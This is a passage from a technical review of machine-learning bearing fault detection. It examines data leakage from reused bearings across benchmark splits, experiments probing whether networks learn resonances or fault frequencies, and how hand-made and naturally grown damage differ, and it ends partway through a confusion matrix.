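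The team reports p-values of 0.011 or less for every gap at Paderborn. These overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if the 20 splits were independent, although all 20 draw on the same 17 bearings. For raw signals the gaps are 0.33 and 0.44, and a better calculation seems unlikely to make them disappear. With the envelope spectrum, the gap between new bearings and a new condition is only 0.11, and the evidence for it is weaker.

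### The same experiment in Cleveland and Ottawa

Using the Case Western Reserve recordings, the team trained each network on only three recordings, one from a bearing with an inner-ring fault, one with an outer-ring fault and one with a ball fault. All three bearings had the same pit size and ran at the same motor load. The network then scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on the same three bearings at the other loads, and about 0.64 on bearings with other pit sizes. The team left out the healthy pair because any use of it risks leakage, so the experiment tested only whether a network can tell the types of fault apart.

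The team also examined the internal features of one of these networks, trained on the smallest pits. For each fault type, they took the 15 features with the most weight in the network's decision and compared their values across all the recordings. The values were nearly the same for recordings of one bearing at four loads, but inconsistent between bearings with the same fault and different pit sizes. Features that counted towards a ball fault also responded to ring faults. Even so, the network reached 0.948 for inner-ring faults in new bearings, against 0.787 for balls and 0.539 for the outer ring, so a network can sometimes learn something from one bearing that carries over to others.

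Including training bearings in the test raised the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06 on the University of Ottawa bench. The experimenters there used 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types (inner ring, outer ring, ball and cage), and recorded each one when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, always at the same speed and load. Vieira and colleagues trained on the healthy and slightly damaged states of 12 bearings. For the leaky test, they replaced the recordings of badly damaged test bearings with recordings of the training bearings in their badly damaged state.

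The gain was probably so small for two reasons. The healthy and slightly damaged cases in the leaky test still came from new bearings, so the leak affected only part of the data. Each training bearing also appeared under both a healthy and a faulty label and had only one type of fault, so recognising the bearing could reveal only what kind of damage to expect. This may explain the gain that remained. Testing on the last fifth of the training recordings still gave almost perfect scores, because the training data included the same bearings in the same state.

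### More training bearings and other inputs

The networks in these experiments were not tuned, so their scores on new bearings could understate what the method can do. In a separate evaluation, the team tuned each model and averaged its AUROC over 100 unit-wise splits. They added a fourth bench, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, whose 33 bearings include 14 with two kinds of damage at once. They also trained a random forest on their list of expert-chosen features for comparison with the network.

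| Bench | Training bearings | Training recordings | Network, raw signal | Network, spectrum | Network, envelope spectrum | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 12 | 36 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Paderborn | 11 | 880 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Case Western Reserve | 13 | 72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hanoi | 14 | 42 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Tuning changed the Paderborn scores by less than 0.03. The network was also large enough for the task, because it fitted its training bearings almost perfectly. Paderborn supplied by far the most training recordings and still produced the lowest network scores for raw signals. The theory of effective sample size predicts this when the recordings come from 11 bearings, although the benches also differ in other ways. Ottawa, for example, has only one operating condition, which makes its test easier.

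To isolate the effect of the number of training bearings, the team varied it while keeping the total amount of training constant. On the Ottawa data, one network made 600 passes through 36 recordings and another made 900 passes through 24 recordings from fewer bearings, so both processed 21,600 examples. The average AUROC rose with the number of training bearings at all four benches, so extra passes through recordings of the same bearings did not make up for having fewer bearings. Training on more bearings leaves fewer for testing. With four of Ottawa's five bearings per fault type in training, only one of each type remains for the test, which makes the result of any single split unreliable.

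The envelope spectrum helped most at Paderborn, where it raised the tuned network's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.80, probably because it discards much of the ringing. The gain was 0.11 at Case Western Reserve, while at Ottawa and Hanoi the envelope spectrum did slightly worse than the raw signal. The random forest beat every version of the network at Case Western Reserve and Hanoi, but lost to its best version at Ottawa and Paderborn. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have helped make neural networks popular in this field, since a flexible model gains most from recognising individual bearings.

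A leaky test can also lead to choosing the wrong input. In the experiment with the unchanged network, the ordinary spectrum scored best in the condition-wise test on the Paderborn recordings, at 0.92 against 0.88 for the envelope spectrum. On bearings not used in training, the ordinary spectrum scored 0.61 and the envelope spectrum 0.77.

The team set the best model for each bench to catch 90% of the cases of each fault type in new bearings. At this setting, the Ottawa model raised false alarms in 7% to 9% of cases without the fault in question for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults, and in 46% for cage faults. The rates at Paderborn were 24% for the inner ring and 60% for the outer ring, and those at Case Western Reserve ranged from 27% to 42%. The cases without the fault in question include bearings with a different kind of damage, so these are not false-alarm rates for healthy bearings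 alone. A maintenance crew would still find most of them hard to tolerate.

### Earlier comparisons and their confounds

The usual generalisation test on the Case Western Reserve data trains a model at one motor load and tests it at another. Hendriks (2021), in *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the same 18 faulty bearings appear at every load. The speeds also hardly differ between loads. Four networks, two of them pretrained on photographs, averaged 85% to 95% accuracy on this test. When he grouped the recordings by pit size instead, so that the training and test faults were on different bearings, accuracy fell sharply.

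Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) published the comparison in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* and concluded that the load-based test lets networks learn features of specific bearings. In the thesis, Hendriks attributes the spread of the practice to the dataset's download page, which does not make it obvious that the bearings are the same, and to later researchers copying the split to compare their results with earlier ones.

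His new split leaves 6 faulty bearings for training instead of 18, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the loss of variety. Recordings from the same pair of healthy bearings are still in both the training and test sets, divided only by load, which should raise the score.

Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, tested conventional classifiers on a random split of the data and on one that kept units apart. On the Case Western Reserve data, keeping units apart lowered the macro-F1 from 0.87 to 0.66 for a support vector machine and from 0.83 to 0.69 for naive Bayes. The fall was steeper on recordings from Xi'an Jiaotong University, where experimenters ran 15 bearings until they failed, with the support vector machine dropping from 0.78 to 0.31. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 89%, because about 92% of the windows in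 that dataset are healthy and it classified most of them correctly.

Several things besides the new bearings could have lowered these scores. In the Case Western Reserve split, the training faults are all at the drive end of the motor and the test faults are all at the fan end, so the bearing's position changes as well as the bearing. The Xi'an test set has three bearings, too few to cover the five kinds of failure in the data. If the classifier assigns any window to a missing kind, the usual calculation of macro-F1 includes that kind in the average with a score of zero.

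Abburi and colleagues used the same two healthy Case Western Reserve bearings in the training, validation and test sets, which raises the score. Their naive Bayes classifier separated healthy from faulty windows without error, but this result is very little evidence of how well it would detect faults in a new bearing.

Matania and colleagues split the Case Western Reserve and Paderborn data into training and test sets by segment, by whole recording, and by whole fault. Splitting by segment put parts of the same recording in both sets, while splitting by fault kept the test faults out of training. They used a random forest and a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. On the Case Western Reserve data, accuracy was close to 90% when they split by segment and dropped significantly when they split by recording. When they split by fault, it fell below the accuracy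 of always guessing the most common label. On the Paderborn data, accuracy stayed high until they split by fault.

This comparison lost less training variety because the team left out one fault at a time, which kept 11 of 12 faults in training at Case Western Reserve and 25 of 26 at Paderborn. Its weakness is that the classifiers received only four numbers per signal: the mean, the variance, the average absolute value, and kurtosis, a measure of how spiky the signal is. None of these contains a fault frequency, so the collapse does not carry over to detectors that measure the rate of the knocks. Matania and colleagues argue that established signal processing can already tell which part of a bearing is damaged, and that a maintenance manager mostly wants to know whether the bearing is healthy, since the crew will replace the whole bearing anyway. But according to Vieira and colleagues, the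 comparison leaves out the healthy recordings, so it does not test whether the classifiers can tell healthy bearings from damaged ones either.

Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, compared splits by run, by day and by part, using data from Paderborn and from their own bench at McMaster University in Canada. They combined features from the ordinary and envelope spectra with three statistical methods that compress many measurements into a few. Accuracy varied by more than 40% depending on the split. They concluded that recordings can differ in ways researchers had not allowed for, beyond the familiar changes of part model, operating condition and sensor position. They do not expect their high scores on the McMaster data to generalise. Vieira and colleagues note that each split had a different training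 set, so the variety of the training data changed along with the test.

Hendriks found a similar pattern in gears. In his thesis, small networks reached up to 99% accuracy on a public gearbox dataset, although a gearbox is more complicated than a single bearing on a bench. He writes that this was almost certainly because data from every experimental run appeared in both the training and the test sets.

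### Six kinds of change on two benches

Knap and colleagues, at the AGH University of Krakow, compared six changes between training and test data rather than a leaky split with a strict one. They assigned each recording to either the training or the test data before cutting it into windows. They trained four conventional classifiers on summary features and four neural networks on the signals. The table shows the best macro-F1 among the conventional classifiers and among the networks. Each network's score is an average over three runs with different random starting values.

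| Change between training and test | Same faulty bearings in both | Classes | Best conventional classifier | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor load (Case Western Reserve) | Yes | 4 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Sampling rate, 12 to 48 kHz (Case Western Reserve) | Yes | 3 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Pit size (Case Western Reserve) | No | 3 | 0.401 | 0.512 |
| Speed, 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute (Paderborn) | Yes | 4 | 0.491 | 0.537 |
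| Damage made with tools to damage from life tests (Paderborn) | No | 3 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| Bearing identity (Paderborn) | No | 4 | 0.355 | 0.326 |

Random guessing among equally common classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three classes and 0.25 with four. The scores for new bearings at Paderborn are therefore only a little better than guessing, while the scores for a new motor load are perfect or nearly perfect. The load test reuses every bearing, including the healthy pair, and the test speed is only about 1% below the slowest training speed.

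Reusing bearings does not guarantee a high score, however. The Paderborn speed test also has the same bearings in the training and test data, but the shaft turns 40% slower in the test data, and the best score is 0.54. The change in speed may also explain why the condition-wise scores of Vieira and colleagues varied so much from split to split at Paderborn. Only one of the four conditions there has a different speed, and leaving that one out is a much harder test than leaving out any other.

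The low scores for a new sampling rate have more to do with data handling than with machines. The benchmark uses windows of 2,048 readings without converting the recordings to a common rate. In training, at 12,000 readings a second, a window lasts 0.17 seconds and covers about five turns of the shaft, but in the test, at 48,000, it lasts 0.04 seconds and covers little more than one. Every pattern in the signal also stretches across four times as many readings in the test. Converting the recordings to one rate, as Vieira and colleagues did, is routine and avoids this problem.

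The bearing-identity test is much weaker than its roughly 19,500 test windows suggest, because they come from only four bearings. Knap and colleagues held out one bearing per class (healthy, outer-ring damage, inner-ring damage and both kinds of damage). If a model misclassifies every window from one of them, the macro-F1 falls at least 0.25 below a perfect score. The standard deviation of 0.008 that they report for the network reflects only the random starting values, since every run held out the same bearings. A different choice of four bearings could change the score much more.

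In the benchmark, models scored much higher when tested on grown damage after training on tool-made damage (0.63) than when only the bearing changed (0.36), even though the first test changes both the bearing and the origin of the fault. The first test has three classes instead of four and covers more damaged bearings, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The benchmark models also lack the envelope spectrum, the input that helped most at Paderborn in the other study. A macro-F1 of 0.33 to 0.36 is therefore evidence that ordinary models struggle with new bearings, but it is not a good estimate of how well the best available method would do.

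### How often published work keeps the units apart

Vieira and colleagues cite reviews by Rauber, Varejão and their co-authors of studies published between 2008 and 2020. Of 41 studies that used the Case Western Reserve data, 40 had designs that allowed very similar recordings in both the training and test sets. A later paper from the same group recommended splitting five public datasets by condition to fix this, but each bearing still appears in both sets.

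Wheat and colleagues examined 55 papers on the Paderborn data, which Vieira and colleagues date to 2020–2024. Six dealt with the problem properly and ten were likely to be affected. The other 39 are in neither group, so the count is good evidence that rigorous splits are rare but weaker evidence that most of the published scores are wrong.

To see whether practice had improved, Vieira and colleagues looked at 18 papers from 2025. They drew ten at random from the relevant papers in *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, a leading journal, and collected eight more from other journals and conferences. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split it by condition, usually the load, and one did not describe its split. None split it by unit. Five papers reported scores of 100%, and all but one reported more than 97%.

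The sample is small, and the eight additional papers were not chosen at random. It includes only studies that train and test on a single dataset, so it does not cover work on transfer between machines. But the scores are in the range that leaky tests produce even with an untuned network, and a reader cannot tell from them which of the 18 methods, if any, would work on a new bearing.

### High scores on strict splits

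Vieira and colleagues name three Paderborn studies that apparently used different bearings for training and testing and still reported strong results, including the original 2016 paper, with 98.3% accuracy. When they followed the published instructions, they could not reproduce these scores.

The protocol uses five bearings per class, trains on three and tests on two, and averages over the ten possible ways to choose the three. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* reuses this protocol and classifies whole four-second recordings, while Vieira and colleagues classify one-second windows. A longer input averages out noise within a recording, but it cannot remove a difference between bearings that persists through every recording. Vieira and colleagues also added two bearings to the original selection, one healthy and one with inner-ring damage, and trained different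 models. None of these differences obviously explains the gap between 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.80.

One failed reproduction does not prove the earlier results wrong, and a particular combination of features may work on these bearings. Someone would have to run the original code on the same ten splits to find out. Until then, the low scores at Paderborn are best read as typical of common methods, and the highest achievable score is still in dispute.

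### When testing on the same unit is fair

Testing a model on the bearings it was trained on can be appropriate. Vieira and colleagues' rule is that the split should match the intended use. An engineer who wants to follow a known crack in one gearbox, for example, needs a model that works on that gearbox at other speeds. The right test is then a condition-wise split on the same unit, because a unit-wise split would measure how well the model works on other gearboxes.

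Even then, the training data should come from earlier recordings and the test data from later ones. Knap and colleagues observe that vibration records are sequences in time, and that a random split lets a model learn from recordings made after the ones it is tested on. The model also needs examples of damage in the unit it will monitor. These are rarely available for a bearing, because the crew normally replaces it once they know it is damaged, and the next bearing is a new unit. A detector that learns only the healthy state of one machine, and raises an alarm when the signal departs from it, does not need such examples. None of the comparisons above tests a detector of this kind, because they all train on labelled faults.

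Plant records often identify the sensor but not the bearing beneath it, which makes it hard to split the data by bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping all the data from a sensor on one side of the train-test split when each sensor sits close to its own bearing, as on a conveyor. They prefer to divide the data by groups of nearby sensors or, where possible, by whole machines, because neighbouring sensors pick up some of the same vibration.

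### The machine stays the same

None of these recordings can be split by machine, because the Ottawa, Hanoi, Cleveland and Paderborn datasets each come from a single test bench. Vieira and colleagues explicitly limit their work to training and testing within one bench, which they consider simpler than transfer between benches. They leave transfer to methods designed for domain shift.

Their best result on new bearings, an AUROC of 0.93 on the Ottawa recordings, therefore applies to replacement bearings in that rig, running at 1,750 revolutions per minute. However they are split, these recordings cannot show how much of that performance would carry over to a second rig built from the same drawings.

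## What the networks respond to: experiments that alter the input

A network may score low on new bearings because the training set was too small, because the new damage was fainter, or because the network learned the training bench's resonances instead of the rate at which a fault produces impacts. The score alone cannot show which. The third cause matters most to anyone who wants to move a detector to a second machine, and researchers can check for it by changing one property of a recording at a time and seeing whether the network's output changes.

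### Averaging and flattening a spectrogram

Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, ran such a test at the bearing manufacturer SKF. They cut drive-end recordings from Case Western Reserve into half-second pieces and turned each into a spectrogram, which plots time against frequency and shows energy as colour. They trained two networks to sort the spectrograms into 12 classes, one healthy and 11 for different pit sizes and locations. The smaller network, with about 70,000 parameters, reached 94.8% accuracy. The larger network, which had 6.5 million parameters and followed a leading published design, reached 96.9%.

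Each row of a spectrogram shows how the energy in one narrow frequency band changes over time. Leaving noise aside, that energy is a product of two factors:

energy(f, t) = |H(f)|² × |F(f, t)|²

H, the transfer function, stays the same throughout a recording, while F, the force of the knocks, rises and falls with each one. The SKF team altered the pictures in two ways. Averaging replaces every value in a row with the row's mean, which erases the rhythm of the knocks but keeps the resonances as bright horizontal stripes. Flattening divides each row by its total energy, so that H cancels and only the changes over time remain. A network that had learned the rhythm should fail on averaged pictures but still work on flattened ones.

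Both networks did the opposite. Averaging barely changed their accuracy, but after flattening they recognised only a few classes, and those only some of the time. The team concluded that the networks had learned each class's average frequency profile, which depends mainly on the rig's resonances.

The averaging result is stronger evidence than the flattening result. Neither kind of altered picture looks like a real recording, and a network's output on pictures unlike its training data is unpredictable. That alone could explain why scores collapsed after flattening, but not why they held up after averaging. Flattening also removes more than the transfer function, because it discards the average energy of the knocks in each band, which may depend on the size of the pit. The SKF team altered only the inputs of networks it had already trained. Training a new network on flattened pictures would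 show whether the remaining information is enough to identify the faults.

The team also fed a network a spectrogram of pure random noise, and the network classified it with high confidence as a 0.021-inch outer-ring pit. This is weaker evidence about resonances than it seems, because the network had to choose among 12 classes, none of which was "something else", and neural networks often give confident answers to meaningless inputs. Such confident errors would still matter in a plant, where a loose sensor cable can also produce a meaningless input.

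### The same test on a second bench

Tests on SKF's own bench gave a similar result. The team engraved rectangular defects from 0.1 to 8 mm long on the outer rings of type 6206 bearings, mounted the bearings at four angles to the load, and recorded them under four loads at 1,500 revolutions per minute. It then trained the two network designs from scratch on these recordings. Their overall F1 scores were 0.837 and 0.880. Averaging again made little difference to the scores, while flattening lowered them steeply.

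Both networks had an F1 of zero on the healthy class, so neither labelled a single healthy test case correctly. Their good overall scores came entirely from distinguishing defect sizes. The team trained new networks for this bench, so the experiment shows that the behaviour recurs but does not measure how a network trained in Cleveland would perform at SKF.

Liefstingh and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most raise the score of the chosen class. The highlighted areas lay along the resonance stripes. When the team grouped the maps for one defect by their pattern, the groups in the Cleveland data corresponded to sensor positions. The networks had apparently learned a separate frequency profile for each path from the fault to a sensor. If so, adding sensors to a bench would give a network more profiles to memorise but would not require it to learn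 what the paths have in common.

These results suggest a likely cause of the low scores in the re-analyses. The ringing changes when a bearing is replaced, so a network that relies on it has little useful information for diagnosing the new one. This explanation also fits the improvement at Paderborn when Vieira and colleagues switched their network from raw signals to envelope spectra, which discard much of the ringing. The link is an inference, because the SKF team did not test its networks on bearings kept out of training.

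### The timing was nearly missing from the pictures

The spectrograms in the SKF experiment are too coarse in time to show the rhythm of knocks from a damaged bearing ring, which limits how far the experiment's conclusion reaches. Each column summarises 256 readings, or 21 milliseconds at 12,000 readings a second. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), a paper on explaining fault detectors, lists fault frequencies of 107.55 Hz for the outer ring and 162.45 Hz for the inner ring on the Cleveland motor. Knocks at these rates come about every 9 and 6 milliseconds, so each column blurs at least two of them together. Neighbouring columns are also about 11 milliseconds apart, too far to follow the rhythm.

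The pictures therefore contained little timing information even before averaging, so the experiment does not show whether the networks would have used the knock rate if it had been visible. Liefstingh and colleagues chose these settings because they resemble common ones in the literature, so the result is relevant to many published detectors that work on spectrograms. It applies less directly to networks that take the raw signal, which contains every knock.

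### Reassembly and real changes in resonance

The stripes that the networks learned could come from the fault or from how the motor was assembled. Liefstingh and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark study of the Cleveland recordings by Wade Smith and Robert Randall, who found that the assembly of the rig affected the vibration more than the bearing defect did. The experimenters put each bearing back into the motor after cutting a pit in it, so each fault was recorded with a different assembly, and a network can learn to recognize either one.

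Liefstingh and colleagues acknowledge that the assembly may not explain all of their networks' success, because a bearing defect can itself change the transfer function. If the defect did contribute this way, the resonance pattern would be a legitimate sign of damage and the bench scores would be more credible, but the pattern would still be a poor sign on another machine. Reading damage from a shifted resonance requires knowing where the resonance was when the machine was healthy, and a network trained on one bench has learned that only for that bench.

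An experimenter could separate the two explanations by removing and reinstalling the same healthy bearing several times. If the label changed from one installation to the next, the network would be responding to the assembly.

### Checking for the fault frequencies

Later studies examined whether networks use the knocks when their input contains them. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) trained three networks on raw signals from Paderborn to separate healthy bearings from bearings with outer-ring damage. They then used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Attributions to single readings in a raw signal are nearly impossible to interpret, so they found a way to compute them for the envelope spectrum instead.

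They split a signal into its outline, or envelope, and the fast oscillation inside it, and kept the oscillation fixed. A simple calculation can then rebuild the signal from the envelope's spectrum, and they placed this calculation in front of the trained network as an extra layer. The network's answers stay the same, but its input is now the envelope spectrum, so existing attribution methods can score each frequency. They measured the soundness of the network's reasoning by the share of credit that fell on the outer-race fault frequency and its ten harmonics, allowing a deviation of 2%.

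The team trained the networks on bearings with tool-made damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute and tested them on bearings with damage from life tests, first at the same speed and then at 900. They compared the networks with a simple rule that raises an alarm when enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the fault frequency and its harmonics. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty signals that raise an alarm.

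| Detector | Precision, 1,500 rpm | Recall, 1,500 rpm | Precision, 900 rpm | Recall, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.991 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| Fully connected network | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.844 |

On faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of its credit on the fault frequencies, followed by the recurrent network and then the fully connected one. Their recall on the life-test bearings followed the same order. This is the most direct evidence that networks that use the knock rate carry over better, but it comes from only three networks, and the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six.

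The high precision is also less impressive than it looks. Paderborn has only six healthy bearings, and the training set has so many healthy signals that it must include all six. Every healthy signal in the tests therefore came from a bearing the networks had trained on. A network could do well by learning to recognise those six and classifying everything else as damaged. The recall figures are more informative, since the five bearings with life-test damage were new to the networks.

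On faults that the envelope rule missed, attribution scores at the fault frequencies were low for all three networks, so the networks must have detected these faults by other signs. Some of these signs may be useful, because an envelope spectrum does not reveal every real fault. Others may be specific to the bench, and the attribution scores do not distinguish between the two.

### High accuracy without the knock rate

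Attribution methods start from real recordings, in which the knocks and the ringing occur together, whereas a simulation can vary the knocks separately. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) generated signals with knocks at the correct fault frequency and others with knocks at random rates, varying the resonance, damping and noise in both groups. They passed the signals through five trained networks and tried to separate the two groups with a straight boundary in the activity of the next-to-last layer. Where this worked, the direction across the boundary represented "knocks at the right rate", and they could test whether moving a real recording's activity in that direction raised the score for the correct fault.

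The separation worked reliably in only two of the five networks, DenseNet and ResNet, although all five had high accuracy on the Cleveland data. A network can therefore do well on that benchmark without representing the knock rate in any form this test can detect. DenseNet and ResNet had almost the same accuracy there, so an engineer comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to choose between them, but DenseNet responded much more to the correct knock rate.

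On Paderborn's tool-made faults, most predictions from both networks were not sensitive to the correct rate. On its life-test faults, DenseNet's sensitivity to that rate was around 80% for outer-ring damage and much lower for inner-ring damage. Consistent with this difference, it identified 89% of the outer-ring signals and 60% of the inner-ring ones. The researchers split these datasets at random, so the scores don't directly measure performance on new bearings.

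### What an attribution map can miss

A network may respond to the correct knock rate only when the knocks excite a particular resonance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CS-SHAP* that methods which look at only the knock rate or only the ringing can give partial or misleading explanations, since different faults may share either one. Their method measures the energy in each frequency band over time, then calculates how often that energy rises and falls. This produces a map on which each point has a ringing frequency and a knock rate. The method estimates how much each point contributes to the network's output.

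*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* includes an inner-ring example from the Cleveland bench in which the 162 Hz knocks appear in ringing near 2.7 and 3.5 kHz, and an outer-ring example in which the 108 Hz knocks appear near 2.9 and 3.4 kHz. A network that detected 162 Hz only in those bands would appear to use the same evidence as an engineer in a test based on the envelope spectrum, but it could still fail on a motor that rings at 4.5 kHz.

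Maps for real recordings are also hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. With simulated signals, the researcher decides which components indicate the fault and can grade the map against them. For real recordings, *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that an expert usually has to judge by eye whether a map is physically plausible. Some methods also produce plausible explanations by design. Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, show users the training examples that a network treated as most similar to the new one. One of their two versions compares the examples only in narrow bands around the expected fault frequency and its next two multiples. This is reasonable for finding similar examples, but it cannot show whether a network relied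 on something outside those bands.

A network's architecture can push it towards the fault frequencies. *A feature extraction interpretability research of one-dimensional convolutional neural networks* (2026) found that stacked layers concentrate on components near the theoretical fault frequencies, and that choosing the number of layers to cover one to three times the fault frequency improved accuracy on a bearing benchmark. This improvement does not establish that such a network does better on a new unit.

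### A change of load in the motor itself

Changing the load on a real motor avoids the usual objection to altering a picture on a computer, that no machine would produce the result. El Joulani, Kalganova and Pamela (2026), in *Unsupervised Feature Space Analysis for Robust Motor Fault Diagnosis*, used recordings of the electric current in a 3-horsepower motor at KAIST, a university in South Korea. The faults were inner-ring damage, shaft misalignment and rotor unbalance, and the torque was 0, 2 or 4 newton-metres. Their network reached 100% accuracy with no load and 53.19% at 4 newton-metres.

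The researchers then grouped the network's internal features by similarity, without using the fault labels. The features consistently divided mainly by load, and the fault types separated only within each load group. The researchers saw similar trends in the Paderborn data.

This fall is much larger than in the usual load test on the Cleveland vibration data, probably partly because of the choice of signal. A motor draws more current to produce more torque, so a change of load alters the input directly. The result is therefore a warning about detectors that use motor current, and it concerns the operating condition rather than the transfer function.

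El Joulani and colleagues tried deleting the directions in which the features vary most, on the assumption that these reflect the load. They found this ineffective because the same directions also carried information about the faults.

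## Faults made by hand and faults that grow

Researchers who need examples of every bearing fault usually damage the bearings themselves. Damage made on purpose is called a seeded fault, and damage that develops while the part is running is called a natural fault. When a detector trained on seeded faults is used on natural damage in another bearing, both the bearing and the kind of damage differ from those in training, and few experiments separate the effects of these two changes.

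### How researchers damage a bearing

Lessmeier and colleagues damaged type 6203 ball bearings in three ways. Spark erosion, which removes metal with electrical discharges, left a trench 0.25 mm long along the rolling direction and 1 to 2 mm deep. Drilling left holes 0.9, 2 or 3 mm across. An electric engraver, guided by hand, left rough patches 1 to 4 mm long. Other laboratories can reproduce the trenches and holes precisely, but the edge between damaged and intact metal is much sharper than in natural damage. The engraved patches are shallower and more irregular, like real pitting.

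The depth of the trench has little effect on the vibration, because a ball 6.75 mm in diameter that rolls over a 0.25 mm gap sinks only two or three thousandths of a millimetre before it meets the far edge. The vibration depends instead on the length of the gap and the sharpness of its edges. In a shallow pit several millimetres long, the ball can touch the floor, so depth and roughness matter more.

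To produce natural damage, the team ran bearings in a separate life-test rig, four to a shaft, under a heavier load than normal and with thin oil that lubricated them poorly. Only 18 of the 108 bearings developed damage, in 33 places. About 70% of this damage was pitting from metal fatigue, and almost all the rest was dents that loose particles had pressed into the outer ring. The balls stayed intact. One bearing, KB24, had a pit 9.4 mm long across the full width of its outer raceway after 15 hours.

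Natural damage also often spreads beyond one spot. Each of the 12 tool-damaged bearings at Paderborn has a single damaged spot, while 8 of the 14 from the life tests have several. Bearings in service can be more badly damaged. *Novel features for the detection of bearing faults in railway vehicles* (2023) compares two damaged bearings from the motor of a commuter train. In one, the researchers made a single hole in the outer ring, 3.5 mm wide and 1.5 mm deep. The other came back from service after about 1.5 million km with damage to its outer ring, rolling elements and cage.

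The ISO 15243 standard divides bearing damage into six modes: fatigue, wear, corrosion, electrical erosion, plastic deformation (such as dents), and fracture. The life-tested bearings in the Paderborn collection cover two of them, with 11 cases of fatigue and 3 of plastic deformation. Testing a model on these bearings therefore doesn't show whether it can detect rust, gradual wear or damage from stray electric current.

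### Why the kind of damage changes the signal

A growing pit changes the pattern of peaks at the fault frequency and its multiples. Baggeröhr, Taal and Gryllias, in *Estimating Spall Severity in Rolling Element Bearings*, explain this with a simple model of a spall, a pit left where the surface has flaked away. A rolling element loses its load as it enters the spall and takes it up again as it leaves, which produces a force pulse about as long as the spall. Let d be the length of the spall and L the distance between neighbouring rolling elements. The strength of the force at k times the fault frequency is then

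f(k) = sin(πkd/L) / (πk)

The force at twice the fault frequency, divided by the force at the fault frequency, is f(2)/f(1) = cos(πd/L). The balls in Paderborn's bearings are about 13 mm apart on the outer raceway, so this ratio is 0.998 for the 0.25 mm trench, 0.57 for a 4 mm spall and zero for a 6.5 mm one. If a classifier has learned the relative heights of these two peaks from narrow trenches, the heights will no longer match as natural damage grows. The model assumes a rectangular pulse, and the transfer function changes the heights further.

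Najah (2026), in the Politecnico di Torino master's thesis *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics*, finds a large difference between tool-made and life-test damage in the Paderborn recordings. Kurtosis, a measure of how spiky a signal is, equals 3 for ordinary random noise. In sample recordings, it was about 11.6 for a tool-made outer-ring fault and 11.8 for an inner-ring one, but only 2.6 and 2.2 for the corresponding life-test faults. The recording of life-test inner-ring damage was weaker and less spiky than the healthy one. Across all 2,559 recordings, the tool-damaged bearings were distinct in signal strength and kurtosis, while the life-tested ones overlapped with the healthy bearings. A detector that learned from tool-made faults to expect strong, spiky signals would miss many of the life-test faults.

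### The Paderborn experiments

Lessmeier and colleagues tested whether training on seeded faults is enough. In one experiment, they trained on a healthy bearing, three bearings with tool-made outer-ring damage and three with tool-made inner-ring damage. They tested on another healthy bearing and ten with life-test damage, five for each ring. Each bearing had 20 recordings at a single operating condition, giving 220 test recordings.

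In another experiment, all the damage came from life tests, and each class had three bearings for training and two for testing. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for both experiments, which were tested only on natural damage.

| Classifier | Vibration, trained on seeded faults | Vibration, trained on natural faults | Motor current, trained on seeded faults | Motor current, trained on natural faults |
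|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65.9 | 98.3 | 26.8 | 66.7 |
| Random forest | 64.1 | 98.3 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| Boosted trees | 62.3 | 83.3 | 38.6 | 81.7 |
| Neural network | 65.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 65.8 |
| Support vector machine | 65.5 | 75.8 | 60.9 | 56.7 |
| Extreme learning machine | 65.9 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 69.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 68.3 |
| Majority vote of all seven | 75.0 | 98.3 | 45.9 | 93.3 |

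The best scores after training on seeded faults were 75.0% with vibration and 60.9% with motor current, compared with 98.3% and 93.3% after training on natural faults. Lessmeier and colleagues concluded that seeded faults are apparently not sufficient as training data for a realistic application.

Training on natural faults helped some methods a great deal and others not at all, which the best scores alone don't show. With vibration data, the neural network, the extreme learning machine (a network with random, untrained inner weights) and the nearest-neighbour classifier all did worse after this training. So did the support vector machine with motor current data. The team suspected overfitting in some of the classifiers, and says it did not tune the neural networks.

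A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class received each label, shows where the 75% comes from:

| True condition | Labelled healthy | Labelled outer ring | Labelled inner ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (20 recordings) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer-ring damage (100) | 0 | 45 | 55 |
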